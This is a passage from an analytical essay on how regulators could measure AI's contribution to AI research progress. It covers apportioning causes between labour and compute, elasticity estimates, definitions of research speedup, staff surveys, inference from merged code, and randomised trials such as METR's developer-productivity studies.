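Geneticists had a similar problem dividing traits such as height between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article) argued that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event if those causes interact. If two men lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick. The contributions of agents and new staff who do the same job can be counted separately, like those of the two bricklayers, but agents and chips are more like the bricks and mortar.

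Lewontin mainly criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a population among their causes. Its results depend on how much each cause varies in that population. If everyone has the same version of a gene, the method attributes none of the differences between people to that gene, however important it is. Similarly, if every team at an AI company uses the same agents, a comparison of teams will attribute none of the differences between them to AI, even if no team could work without it.

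*Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, argues that whether one can ask how much each cause contributed depends on how the causes combine. If gravity and an electric field pull a particle in the same direction, their forces add up, so a physicist can work out how much of the acceleration comes from each. But the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, so there is no sensible way to say how much of it comes from each mass.

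### When logarithms separate the causes

Research output in the √(LK) example also depends on a product, but as with effective compute, logarithms turn it into a sum:

$$\log Y = \tfrac{1}{2}\log L + \tfrac{1}{2}\log K$$

Quadrupling labour doubles output whether the developer has one unit of compute or four. Quadrupling compute doubles it again, and 2 × 2 = 4. On a logarithmic scale, each cause accounts for exactly half of the growth, whichever came first. With a as labour's exponent, the general version is

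$$\text{growth in } \log Y = a \times \text{growth in } \log L + (1 - a) \times \text{growth in } \log K$$

This is growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's economic growth among labour, capital and a remainder called the Solow residual. They usually interpret the residual as better technology. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers typically estimate algorithmic efficiency the same way, as the rise in capability that training compute doesn't explain. A regulator could treat the growth that staff and chips don't explain as AI's contribution, but that figure would also include the effects of every other cause the regulator hadn't measured.

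Growth accounting works only if the analyst knows the exponents. Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, while Cotra gives them roughly equal weight. Doubling research output by increasing labour alone would take about a 3.5-fold increase with Greenblatt's exponents and a fourfold increase with equal ones. Kwa uses Greenblatt's to show how far output could rise before AI's contribution reached a factor of 2. If AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast while compute grew eightfold, output would rise 5.1-fold, with AI contributing a factor of 2 and compute a factor of about 2.5.

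These exponents are assumptions, and other plausible values could change the verdict. If labour quadruples, it multiplies output by 1.5 with an exponent of 0.3, but by 2.6 with an exponent of 0.7. (Cunningham and colleagues infer exponents from each input's share of spending, which assumes that companies minimise their costs.)

When labour and compute are strong complements, their exponents change as the inputs grow. In the harmonic mean, labour's exponent is K / (L + K), which starts at one half. If the developer quadruples its labour first, the exponent falls to one fifth, because compute is scarce relative to labour. If it quadruples its compute first, labour's exponent rises to four fifths. As a result, the agents multiply output by 1.6 if they are added before the chips and by 2.5 if they are added afterwards.

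On a logarithmic scale, AI therefore accounts for either 34% or 66% of the same fourfold increase. Two developers could start and finish the year with identical staff, agents and chips but get different figures only because one bought its chips in January and the other in December.

Strong complements also limit what agents can do without more chips. In the harmonic mean, if compute stays at 1, research output cannot exceed 2, however many agents the developer runs. If compute rises to 4, the ceiling rises to 8. A rule that allowed AI to double research output would never restrict a developer whose compute stayed fixed, but that developer could break the rule after expanding its data centres.

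### Shapley values and fair division

One way to deal with the order of events is to use the Shapley value, which averages how much a cause adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. Ho and colleagues used it to divide past gains between scaling and algorithms.

Two causes can come in only two orders. In the √(LK) example, if agents come first, they raise output from 1 to 2, adding 1. If they come second, they raise it from 2 to 4, adding 2. The average is 1.5, half of the total gain of 3. In the harmonic mean example, agents add 0.6 if they come first and 2.4 if they come second, which also averages 1.5. Chips get the other half in both cases.

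The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a gain among its causes that meets four conditions: the portions add up to the whole gain, causes with interchangeable roles get equal portions, a cause that never changes the result gets nothing, and each cause's portion of two gains combined is the sum of its portions of each. These conditions make it a reasonable way to share profits among partners.

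The Shapley value doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Without the agents, output would have been 2 in the first example and 1.6 in the second, not the 2.5 that a portion of 1.5 might suggest. The Shapley value gives AI 50% in every row of the table, although removing AI would lose anywhere from half of the gain to all of it.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides the causes. Suppose a developer using the harmonic mean counts its new chips and the electricity to run them as two causes, each useless without the other. The larger K then raises the agents' contribution only if they are added last, which happens in a third of the possible orders instead of half. Their share falls from 50% to 40%, even though the research is the same.

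### Estimates of the elasticity

The only direct estimates of the elasticity between research labour and compute come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee:

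$$\log\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \log\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour and compute are easy substitutes. For example, researchers with less compute might choose their experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at near-frontier scale, because lessons from a small model may not apply to one a thousand times larger. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

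The results differ so much because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because frontier models were growing so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a larger share of their money on compute. Given the falling price per unit, that is what they would do if compute could replace labour. But given the rising price per experiment, the larger share suggests that they probably can't replace compute easily.

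Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their robustness tests. The second version's estimate was always near or below zero. In the first version, however, calculating compute prices differently reduced the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Values below 1 indicate complements, but 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, so even the case for easy substitution depends on how one measures compute prices.

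The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of each company's training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but a change in the ratio over time would distort both estimates. The fixed ratio is an especially serious problem for the second version because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data.

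Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call these findings inconclusive. They also decline to choose a production function for people, AI and compute, because too little is known about how human and AI researchers differ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. In their view, whether compute is a bottleneck depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might improve these methods. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as strong complements but leaves out experiment compute, so it does not address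 this question.

Kwa offers some evidence about a different elasticity, the one between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else. Even if coding then took no time, they could do only twice as much of their other work. If code and other work were perfect complements, they would have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold increase rules out perfect complementarity.

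An elasticity of 0.3 would require AI to have made coding about 114 times as fast. Kwa considers that implausible and accepts no value below about 0.5. Wordier code alone wouldn't explain away the evidence against perfect complements, since output would still have risen fourfold if half of the new lines were padding. But the argument assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time, and Kwa acknowledges that they may also write it because coding has become fun.

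Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to get better evidence on labour and compute. The most expensive is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expect doubling both to double progress, they would expect doubling researchers alone to give 41% more progress if the elasticity is 1, and 33% more if it is 0.5. Few managers could tell a 41% gain from a 33% gain, so a survey might rule out extreme elasticities but would probably leave a wide range of middle values possible.

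### A rule that only removes the AI

A supporter of gain thresholds can reply that a rule needs only the difference between progress with AI and progress without it, so the gain doesn't have to be divided among AI, people and compute. Even if removing the chips would have reduced progress just as much, that is no reason to ignore the reduction from removing the AI.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives this reply a philosophical basis. Northcott defines the strength of a cause as

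$$E(C_1 \text{ and } W) - E(C_0 \text{ and } W)$$

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is the alternative to it and W is the background conditions. In an invented example, a plant of a genetically modified breed grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser and 55 with average fertiliser, so the better fertiliser contributes 30. A normal breed with the expensive fertiliser would have reached 80, so the choice of breed contributes 5. Both figures are meaningful for this one plant, and nobody should expect them to add up to 85.

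The reply is sound, so contributions totalling 160% do not rule out a gain threshold. However, Northcott stresses that the strength of a cause has no single value, because it depends on the background conditions and on the alternative it is compared with.

The gain from AI research assistance depends on how much compute the developer has. In the √(LK) example, agents that raise labour from 1 to 4 add 1 unit of output when K is 1, 2 units when K is 4 and 4 units when K is 16. A developer could therefore exceed a limit of 3 units by buying chips, without changing its use of AI. A limit on the ratio of output with agents to output without them avoids this, because the agents double output in all three cases. If output is instead the harmonic mean of labour and compute, the ratio also rises with compute, from 1.6 to 2.5 to 3.4. A rule should still use the ratio, which depends less on the developer's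 chips, but neither measure can fully isolate AI's contribution if labour and compute are strong complements.

The removal test also works in cases where Anthropic's cause condition, which distinguishes automation from compute and headcount, may not. Suppose labour and compute both double in the √(LK) example, so that output doubles too. If only one had doubled, output would have risen by a factor of 1.41, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the doubling. But if AI supplied the extra labour, progress is 1.41 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

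The choice of alternative is harder. A developer without today's agents might have no AI tools, last year's models or simple code completion. It would also use its chips differently. Northcott sets aside such changes in background conditions, which is reasonable for fertiliser, but at an AI company their effect could be large. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the agents in the √(LK) example occupy chips that could otherwise raise K from 4 to 5, output without the agents would be 2.24 instead of 2.

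The test also depends on the uncertain elasticity, because someone has to calculate what the developer's output would have been without AI. In the example where both inputs quadruple, removing the agents eliminates 56% of the gain if σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, and all of it if σ is zero, as their second estimate suggests.

Finally, the result depends on when AI is assumed to be removed. Cotra argues that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to speed up researchers more and more to maintain the faster pace. Suppose people alone add 1 unit to algorithmic efficiency each year, people with AI add 2, and efficiency starts at 1. After three years with AI, efficiency is 7 and is growing at 2/7, or 29% a year. If the developer gave up AI now, growth would fall to 1/7, or 14%, so AI appears to double the pace. If the developer had never used AI, efficiency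 would be only 4, many easy discoveries would remain, and people alone would be improving it by 1/4, or 25% a year. Compared with that, AI makes current progress only 1.14 times as fast. A rule about progress "without AI" therefore needs to specify the date from which the developer is assumed to have gone without it.

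## Capping research speedup instead of capability gains

A rule could instead limit the research speedup, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. OpenAI's High level resembles such a rule, because it concerns the help each researcher gets. A cap on speedup needs no capability index or baseline rate of progress, and an inspector could check it months before the resulting model exists. But the cap needs an exact definition, because people use "speedup" for at least four quantities.

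### Four meanings of speedup

The simplest measure of speedup is task speed. Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week with AI. They spend 38 hours on important work that would have taken 60 hours by hand. In the other two hours, an agent builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken the researcher another 60 hours. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher has worked three times as fast.

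The value of the work has risen much less, because without AI the researcher would never have spent 60 hours on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth only as much as four hours of ordinary unassisted work, the week produced the equivalent of 64 hours of such work instead of 40, a 1.6-fold gain.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this second measure more exactly. It considers a company that gives up AI but whose employees can all do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. The research speedup is how many times faster they would have to be for the company to be indifferent between this and keeping AI. Multiplying the staff by the same factor would help much less than speeding everyone up.

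The output of the whole research team, meaning how fast it improves training methods, rises less again because the team also needs compute for experiments. With Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55, a speedup of 1.6 raises it 1.3-fold. Capability progress rises least, because part of it comes from larger training runs. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace,

$$\text{progress multiplier} = s \times u^{a} + (1 - s)$$

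where u is the research speedup, a is the exponent on labour and s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. Redwood Research takes s to be about two-thirds, which gives a multiplier of 1.2.

The same developer could therefore truthfully report a speedup of 3, 1.6, 1.3 or 1.2. The developer would exceed a twofold cap only if the cap applied to task speed.

### From doubled progress back to labour

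Cotra worked through this chain in reverse in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Cotra asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI caused the doubling.

If training compute stays on its old trend, a doubling requires training methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The chain starts from this figure, which Cotra widens to between two and three times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

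The next step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that their effects multiply, and that experiment compute has not sped up either. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so the speedup must be the square of the required gain in output, or roughly 4 to 9.

Finally, Cotra allows for easy ideas running out sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but Cotra assumes that the human workforce can't grow much faster than before. After several months of faster progress, the necessary speedup might be about tenfold, a figure that Cotra reached by judgement rather than a formula and calls very uncertain. Each researcher would then do ten days of work in one, which Cotra doubts Anthropic could have achieved through any amount of hiring.

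Other assumptions give very different answers. Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and the table's figures for them come from the formula above.

| Assumptions | Research speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 |
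| Cotra, before easy ideas run out | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months of faster progress | About 10 |
| Model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 |

Anthropic says that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research is very sceptical that a true 40-fold speedup would only double progress. It suspects that the fourfold figure mostly captured a general impression, or that Anthropic relies on an unpublished model whose results are much less worrying than those of the public models.

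Kwa uses the same exponents as Redwood Research but gets 3.5 instead of 5.3 because the 3.5 is for doubling research output alone. A drafter who wanted a speedup cap to prevent a doubling of capability progress would have to use 5.3.

Inferring speedup from progress also magnifies errors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's interval for the acceleration runs from about 1.3 to 3. With Redwood Research's preferred values, those limits correspond to speedups of 2 and 12. A regulator using this method must also first measure the progress and decide how much of it AI caused, the steps a speedup cap was supposed to avoid. The cap is therefore a real alternative only if someone can measure speedup directly.

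### Asking researchers

The cheapest way to measure it is to ask. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about task speed, and the median answer was threefold. Three others were about value:

- how long last month's work would have taken without AI, counting only work of equal value
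- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The medians for these ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one version of the question, respondents estimated the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

The gap between speed and value is what we would expect from the dashboard example. But the answers also show that people find such questions hard. The questions about time and fractions should have given matching answers, since someone who would have needed twice as long would have produced half as much in the same time, but the results differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that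 both had overstated the gain.

The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of an earlier METR trial in which developers had badly overestimated how much AI helped them.

Anthropic has asked its staff how much AI speeds up their work, and their estimates have risen quickly. In a forum thread, wunan quotes a median of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, was fourfold. Cotra says that by November staff were informally reporting a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models.

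Cotra is surprised by how well the last figure matches the calculated speedup of 10. The match is weak evidence, because it isn't clear which kind of speedup the staff had in mind. If they meant task speed, and value lags behind speed at Anthropic as much as it does in METR's survey, a twelvefold speedup would correspond to a research speedup of 5.6 to 8.

The earlier surveys were also small or informal. Fewer than 20 people answered the surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the Mythos Preview survey was a Slack poll of 130 people. When Anthropic cited survey results in its February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) judged that they provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

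To improve surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity rather than individual users. It also suggests asking people what they would accept to go without AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who fully understand the different definitions than a random sample, and would prefer that an outside organisation run the survey.

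### Inferring speedup from merged code

Kwa tried to avoid opinions altogether by starting from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. If coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time, AI helps with nothing else, and the two kinds of work combine as in the √(LK) example, then

$$\text{research speedup} = 8^{\beta}$$

With β at one half, the speedup is √8, or 2.83.

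Kwa shows that this result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will have moved much of their time away from coding, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 2), they will have moved most of their time into coding, so they need to code only about five times as fast. The research speedup is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

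The result depends much more on β, which Kwa sets at one half because that is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The speedup is exactly 2 if coding used to take up a third of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

The more serious doubts are about the code itself. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he allows for this. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's early trial, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it would be without AI, the middle of that range, real output has risen only 4.4-fold and the speedup falls to about 2.

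Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and reached 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. Newer models don't seem to be much wordier than the ones they replaced.

A METR colleague who read a draft still thought that Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a speedup of 1.6. A reader added that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such code may be well worth writing but does little to improve the next model. Another reader, who builds software with agents, reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about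 as often.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The objection about product code is probably the strongest reason for a lower estimate, and Anthropic could answer it by counting research code separately.

Redwood Research guessed a speedup of about 1.55 for Anthropic in spring and early summer 2026, Kwa estimated 2.5, and Anthropic's staff reported 4. A twofold cap would have had no effect if the speedup was 1.55, but Anthropic would have been well over the cap if it was 4.

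### Time records and budgets

Companies could also collect records that don't depend on estimating what would have happened without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside groups to track. Some concern safety and oversight. The table lists the metrics most relevant to speedup.

| Metric | Sign of more automation | Other possible explanations or gaps |
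|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, recorded by software that classifies what is on their screens | Less time writing code, more time directing AI and checking its work | New company priorities; the software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding cycles; automation can also make people more valuable for a time |
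| Distribution of compute | More compute for internal agents, especially relative to customers' use | More efficient models; changes in customer demand |
| Capital share, or compute as a percentage of research spending | A rising percentage | Larger training runs; chip prices; waste |
| Permission lists, which state what agents may do without approval | Agents may take important actions alone | Staff may not follow the written policy |

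The capital share is one of the easiest metrics to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a developer spends $600 million a year on research compute and $400 million on staff and everything else, a capital share of 60%. If it doubles its compute spending to run larger experiments, the share rises to 75%, even though its agents do no more than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest reading it alongside the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra chips were running agents or training models.

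These metrics measure how far automation has spread, not how much it speeds up research. A company could automate nearly every task while one remaining human job, such as choosing research directions, still limited the pace of progress. Automating that job might then speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics.

Budgets can also be used to estimate AI's effect on research if, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Estimates they cite imply that one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more agents. If agents account for a tenth of the budget, each point therefore raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%.

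By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips once each point raised research effort by about 15%. On these figures, that would require agents to take up at least half of the research budget. The fourfold self-report gives a higher estimate of the current effect, about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from a model from February 2025. That is below 15%, but it is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. A regulator could check the budget figure more easily than the survey, but almost no public data exists on what companies spend on running agents for research.

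### What a cap would control

A developer could comply with a speedup cap more easily than with a gain threshold. It could limit the number of agents each team runs, or keep its newest model away from its researchers, and see the effect on their work within weeks. Under a gain threshold, it might not learn that it had exceeded the threshold until after it had trained a model.

A fixed cap would also limit how long an acceleration could last. Suppose AI makes researchers five times as fast and the cap stops the speedup there. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort rises 2.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort in the long run. Progress would therefore be faster until the developer's methods were 2.2 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and then return to its normal pace. At a normal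 gain of threefold a year, that is a lead of about nine months. Without a cap, the speedup and the lead could both keep growing.

However, a cap could also restrict help that does little for capabilities. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint on faster progress was how long experiments take to run. One mentioned a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. A company in that position might exceed a cap of 5 while its models improved only slightly faster.

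Speedup estimates also gave poor early warning in 2026. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 in April implied a progress multiplier of about 1.2, and Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The staff's fourfold figure, which almost everyone discounted, implied a multiplier of 1.75, which was closer. The comparison is loose because the speedup may have grown a lot after April, but it suggests that people can be too sceptical of self-reports.

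Measuring the speedup is likely to get harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many developers now refuse to take part in studies that require them to work without AI. New researchers may never have done the job without it. If agents begin to run whole projects, measuring how much faster they make human staff will miss most of their contribution. Before then, an inspector would have good reason to look more closely if reported value rose sharply and agents took up a growing share of the budget. Neither sign is precise enough to distinguish a speedup of 4 from a speedup of 6, but on Redwood Research's assumptions, the first would keep progress below a doubling and the second would push it above.

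## What randomised trials can show

A researcher who reports that AI has doubled their output is comparing what they produced with a guess at what they would have produced without it. Comparing AI enthusiasts with people who avoid it is also unreliable, because the better programmers may have adopted the tools first. Comparing one person's AI-assisted tasks with their other tasks has a similar problem, because people tend to use AI where they expect it to help.

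In a randomised controlled trial, chance determines who uses AI, or on which tasks. Researchers cannot observe how long any particular task would have taken under the other condition. But over many tasks, random assignment puts about as many difficult ones in each group, so the group without AI shows roughly how long the other group's tasks would have taken without it. As *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, researchers can therefore attribute the difference in results to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences.

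### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

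Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. Listing the jobs first matters because AI can raise many measures of output without anyone getting more done. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%. But a developer can also complete more tasks by splitting one job into three, which makes no difference when the list is fixed in advance.

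When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their hours and usually recorded their screens. The trial then estimated

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrected for this.

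Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI actually took 119 with it, but the developers thought it took 80, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

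The recordings show developers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the projects' size and the models' unreliability. They found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

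"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" warns against applying its result to unfamiliar code, new projects or later models. The 19% slowdown it reports is now only of historical interest, because the tools it tested are long out of date. The developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up, even when asked straight after doing the work, and this is still a reason to distrust surveys.

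### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
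| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both intervals include zero. But many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

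This can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each. With AI, all ten take 62 hours instead of 100, so the developer works 1.6 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial compares 54 hours with 60 and finds a speedup of 1.1.

Some selection of tasks had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more.

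The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how many hours the first task had taken.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains within the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If the missing tasks resembled the 12% group, including them would hardly change the result. Developers believe that AI speeds up the missing tasks far more. The data can't show whether they are right, and the first trial showed how unreliable such beliefs can be.

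### A trial of machine-learning research

Both trials covered ordinary software development. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot closer to AI research. All participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

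This design avoids many of the problems in the second trial. Participants did not have to give up AI and could not hold back tasks, and counting only active time accounted for the hours when an agent was working alone. But the design compares two models, so it does not provide the comparison with no AI that a gain threshold needs.

METR could link several such comparisons. To take an invented figure, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be by hand, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. However, some people in the oldest comparison would still have to work without AI, and errors would multiply. Four comparisons that were each 20% too high would roughly double the final figure.

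A single task that a program can score is also a narrow sample of research. In July, METR (2026) noted that agents might solve many textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use.

### From a person's task to a laboratory's next model

Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only the average effect of AI on a person's task, whereas a gain threshold depends on how much a whole laboratory's use of AI improves its next model. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages, and such a trial provides evidence about only the first, in which more capable models supply more research labour.

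A regulator also can't simply run the trial inside a laboratory and scale up the result, because trials normally assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Researchers who share code, results and chips constantly affect one another's work, a problem statisticians call interference.

A randomised trial can overstate how much AI increases a laboratory's output when the researchers share compute. For example, ten researchers might each submit ten experiments a week to a cluster that can run 100. In the trial, five of them receive AI and begin submitting 30 each, while the others still submit ten. The cluster now receives 200 requests a week and runs half of each person's, so the AI users complete 15 experiments each and their colleagues complete five. The trial's estimate would be that AI triples a researcher's output, but the laboratory still runs 100 experiments a week.

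Help between colleagues can bias the result the other way. If an AI user repairs a data pipeline that everyone relies on, the whole laboratory speeds up, but the difference between the two groups doesn't change. AI can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites monitoring data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals' gains persisted, but code-review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. This evidence isn't randomised, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. A trial that timed only the author of the code would miss the reviewer's extra hours. If the reviewers were in the group without AI, those hours would slow that group's own work and make AI look more helpful than it was.

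Trials can also miss AI's contribution to research ideas. METR's first two trials fixed the tasks before deciding who could use AI, which prevents people from inflating their output but excludes any benefit from choosing better tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. In AI research, a good proposal can matter more than thousands of saved hours, but a trial with a few hundred two-hour tasks would almost certainly contain nothing as important as the move to transformers.

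Finally, the tools change during the trial. If the speedup rises from 1.5 to 2.5 over six months, the trial's estimate will be about 2, which is too high for the start and too low for the end. Giving everyone a fixed version of the model avoids this, but then the result applies to a model that the laboratory may already have replaced. Fable 5, for example, came out about four months after Opus 4.6.

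### Randomising a laboratory's teams

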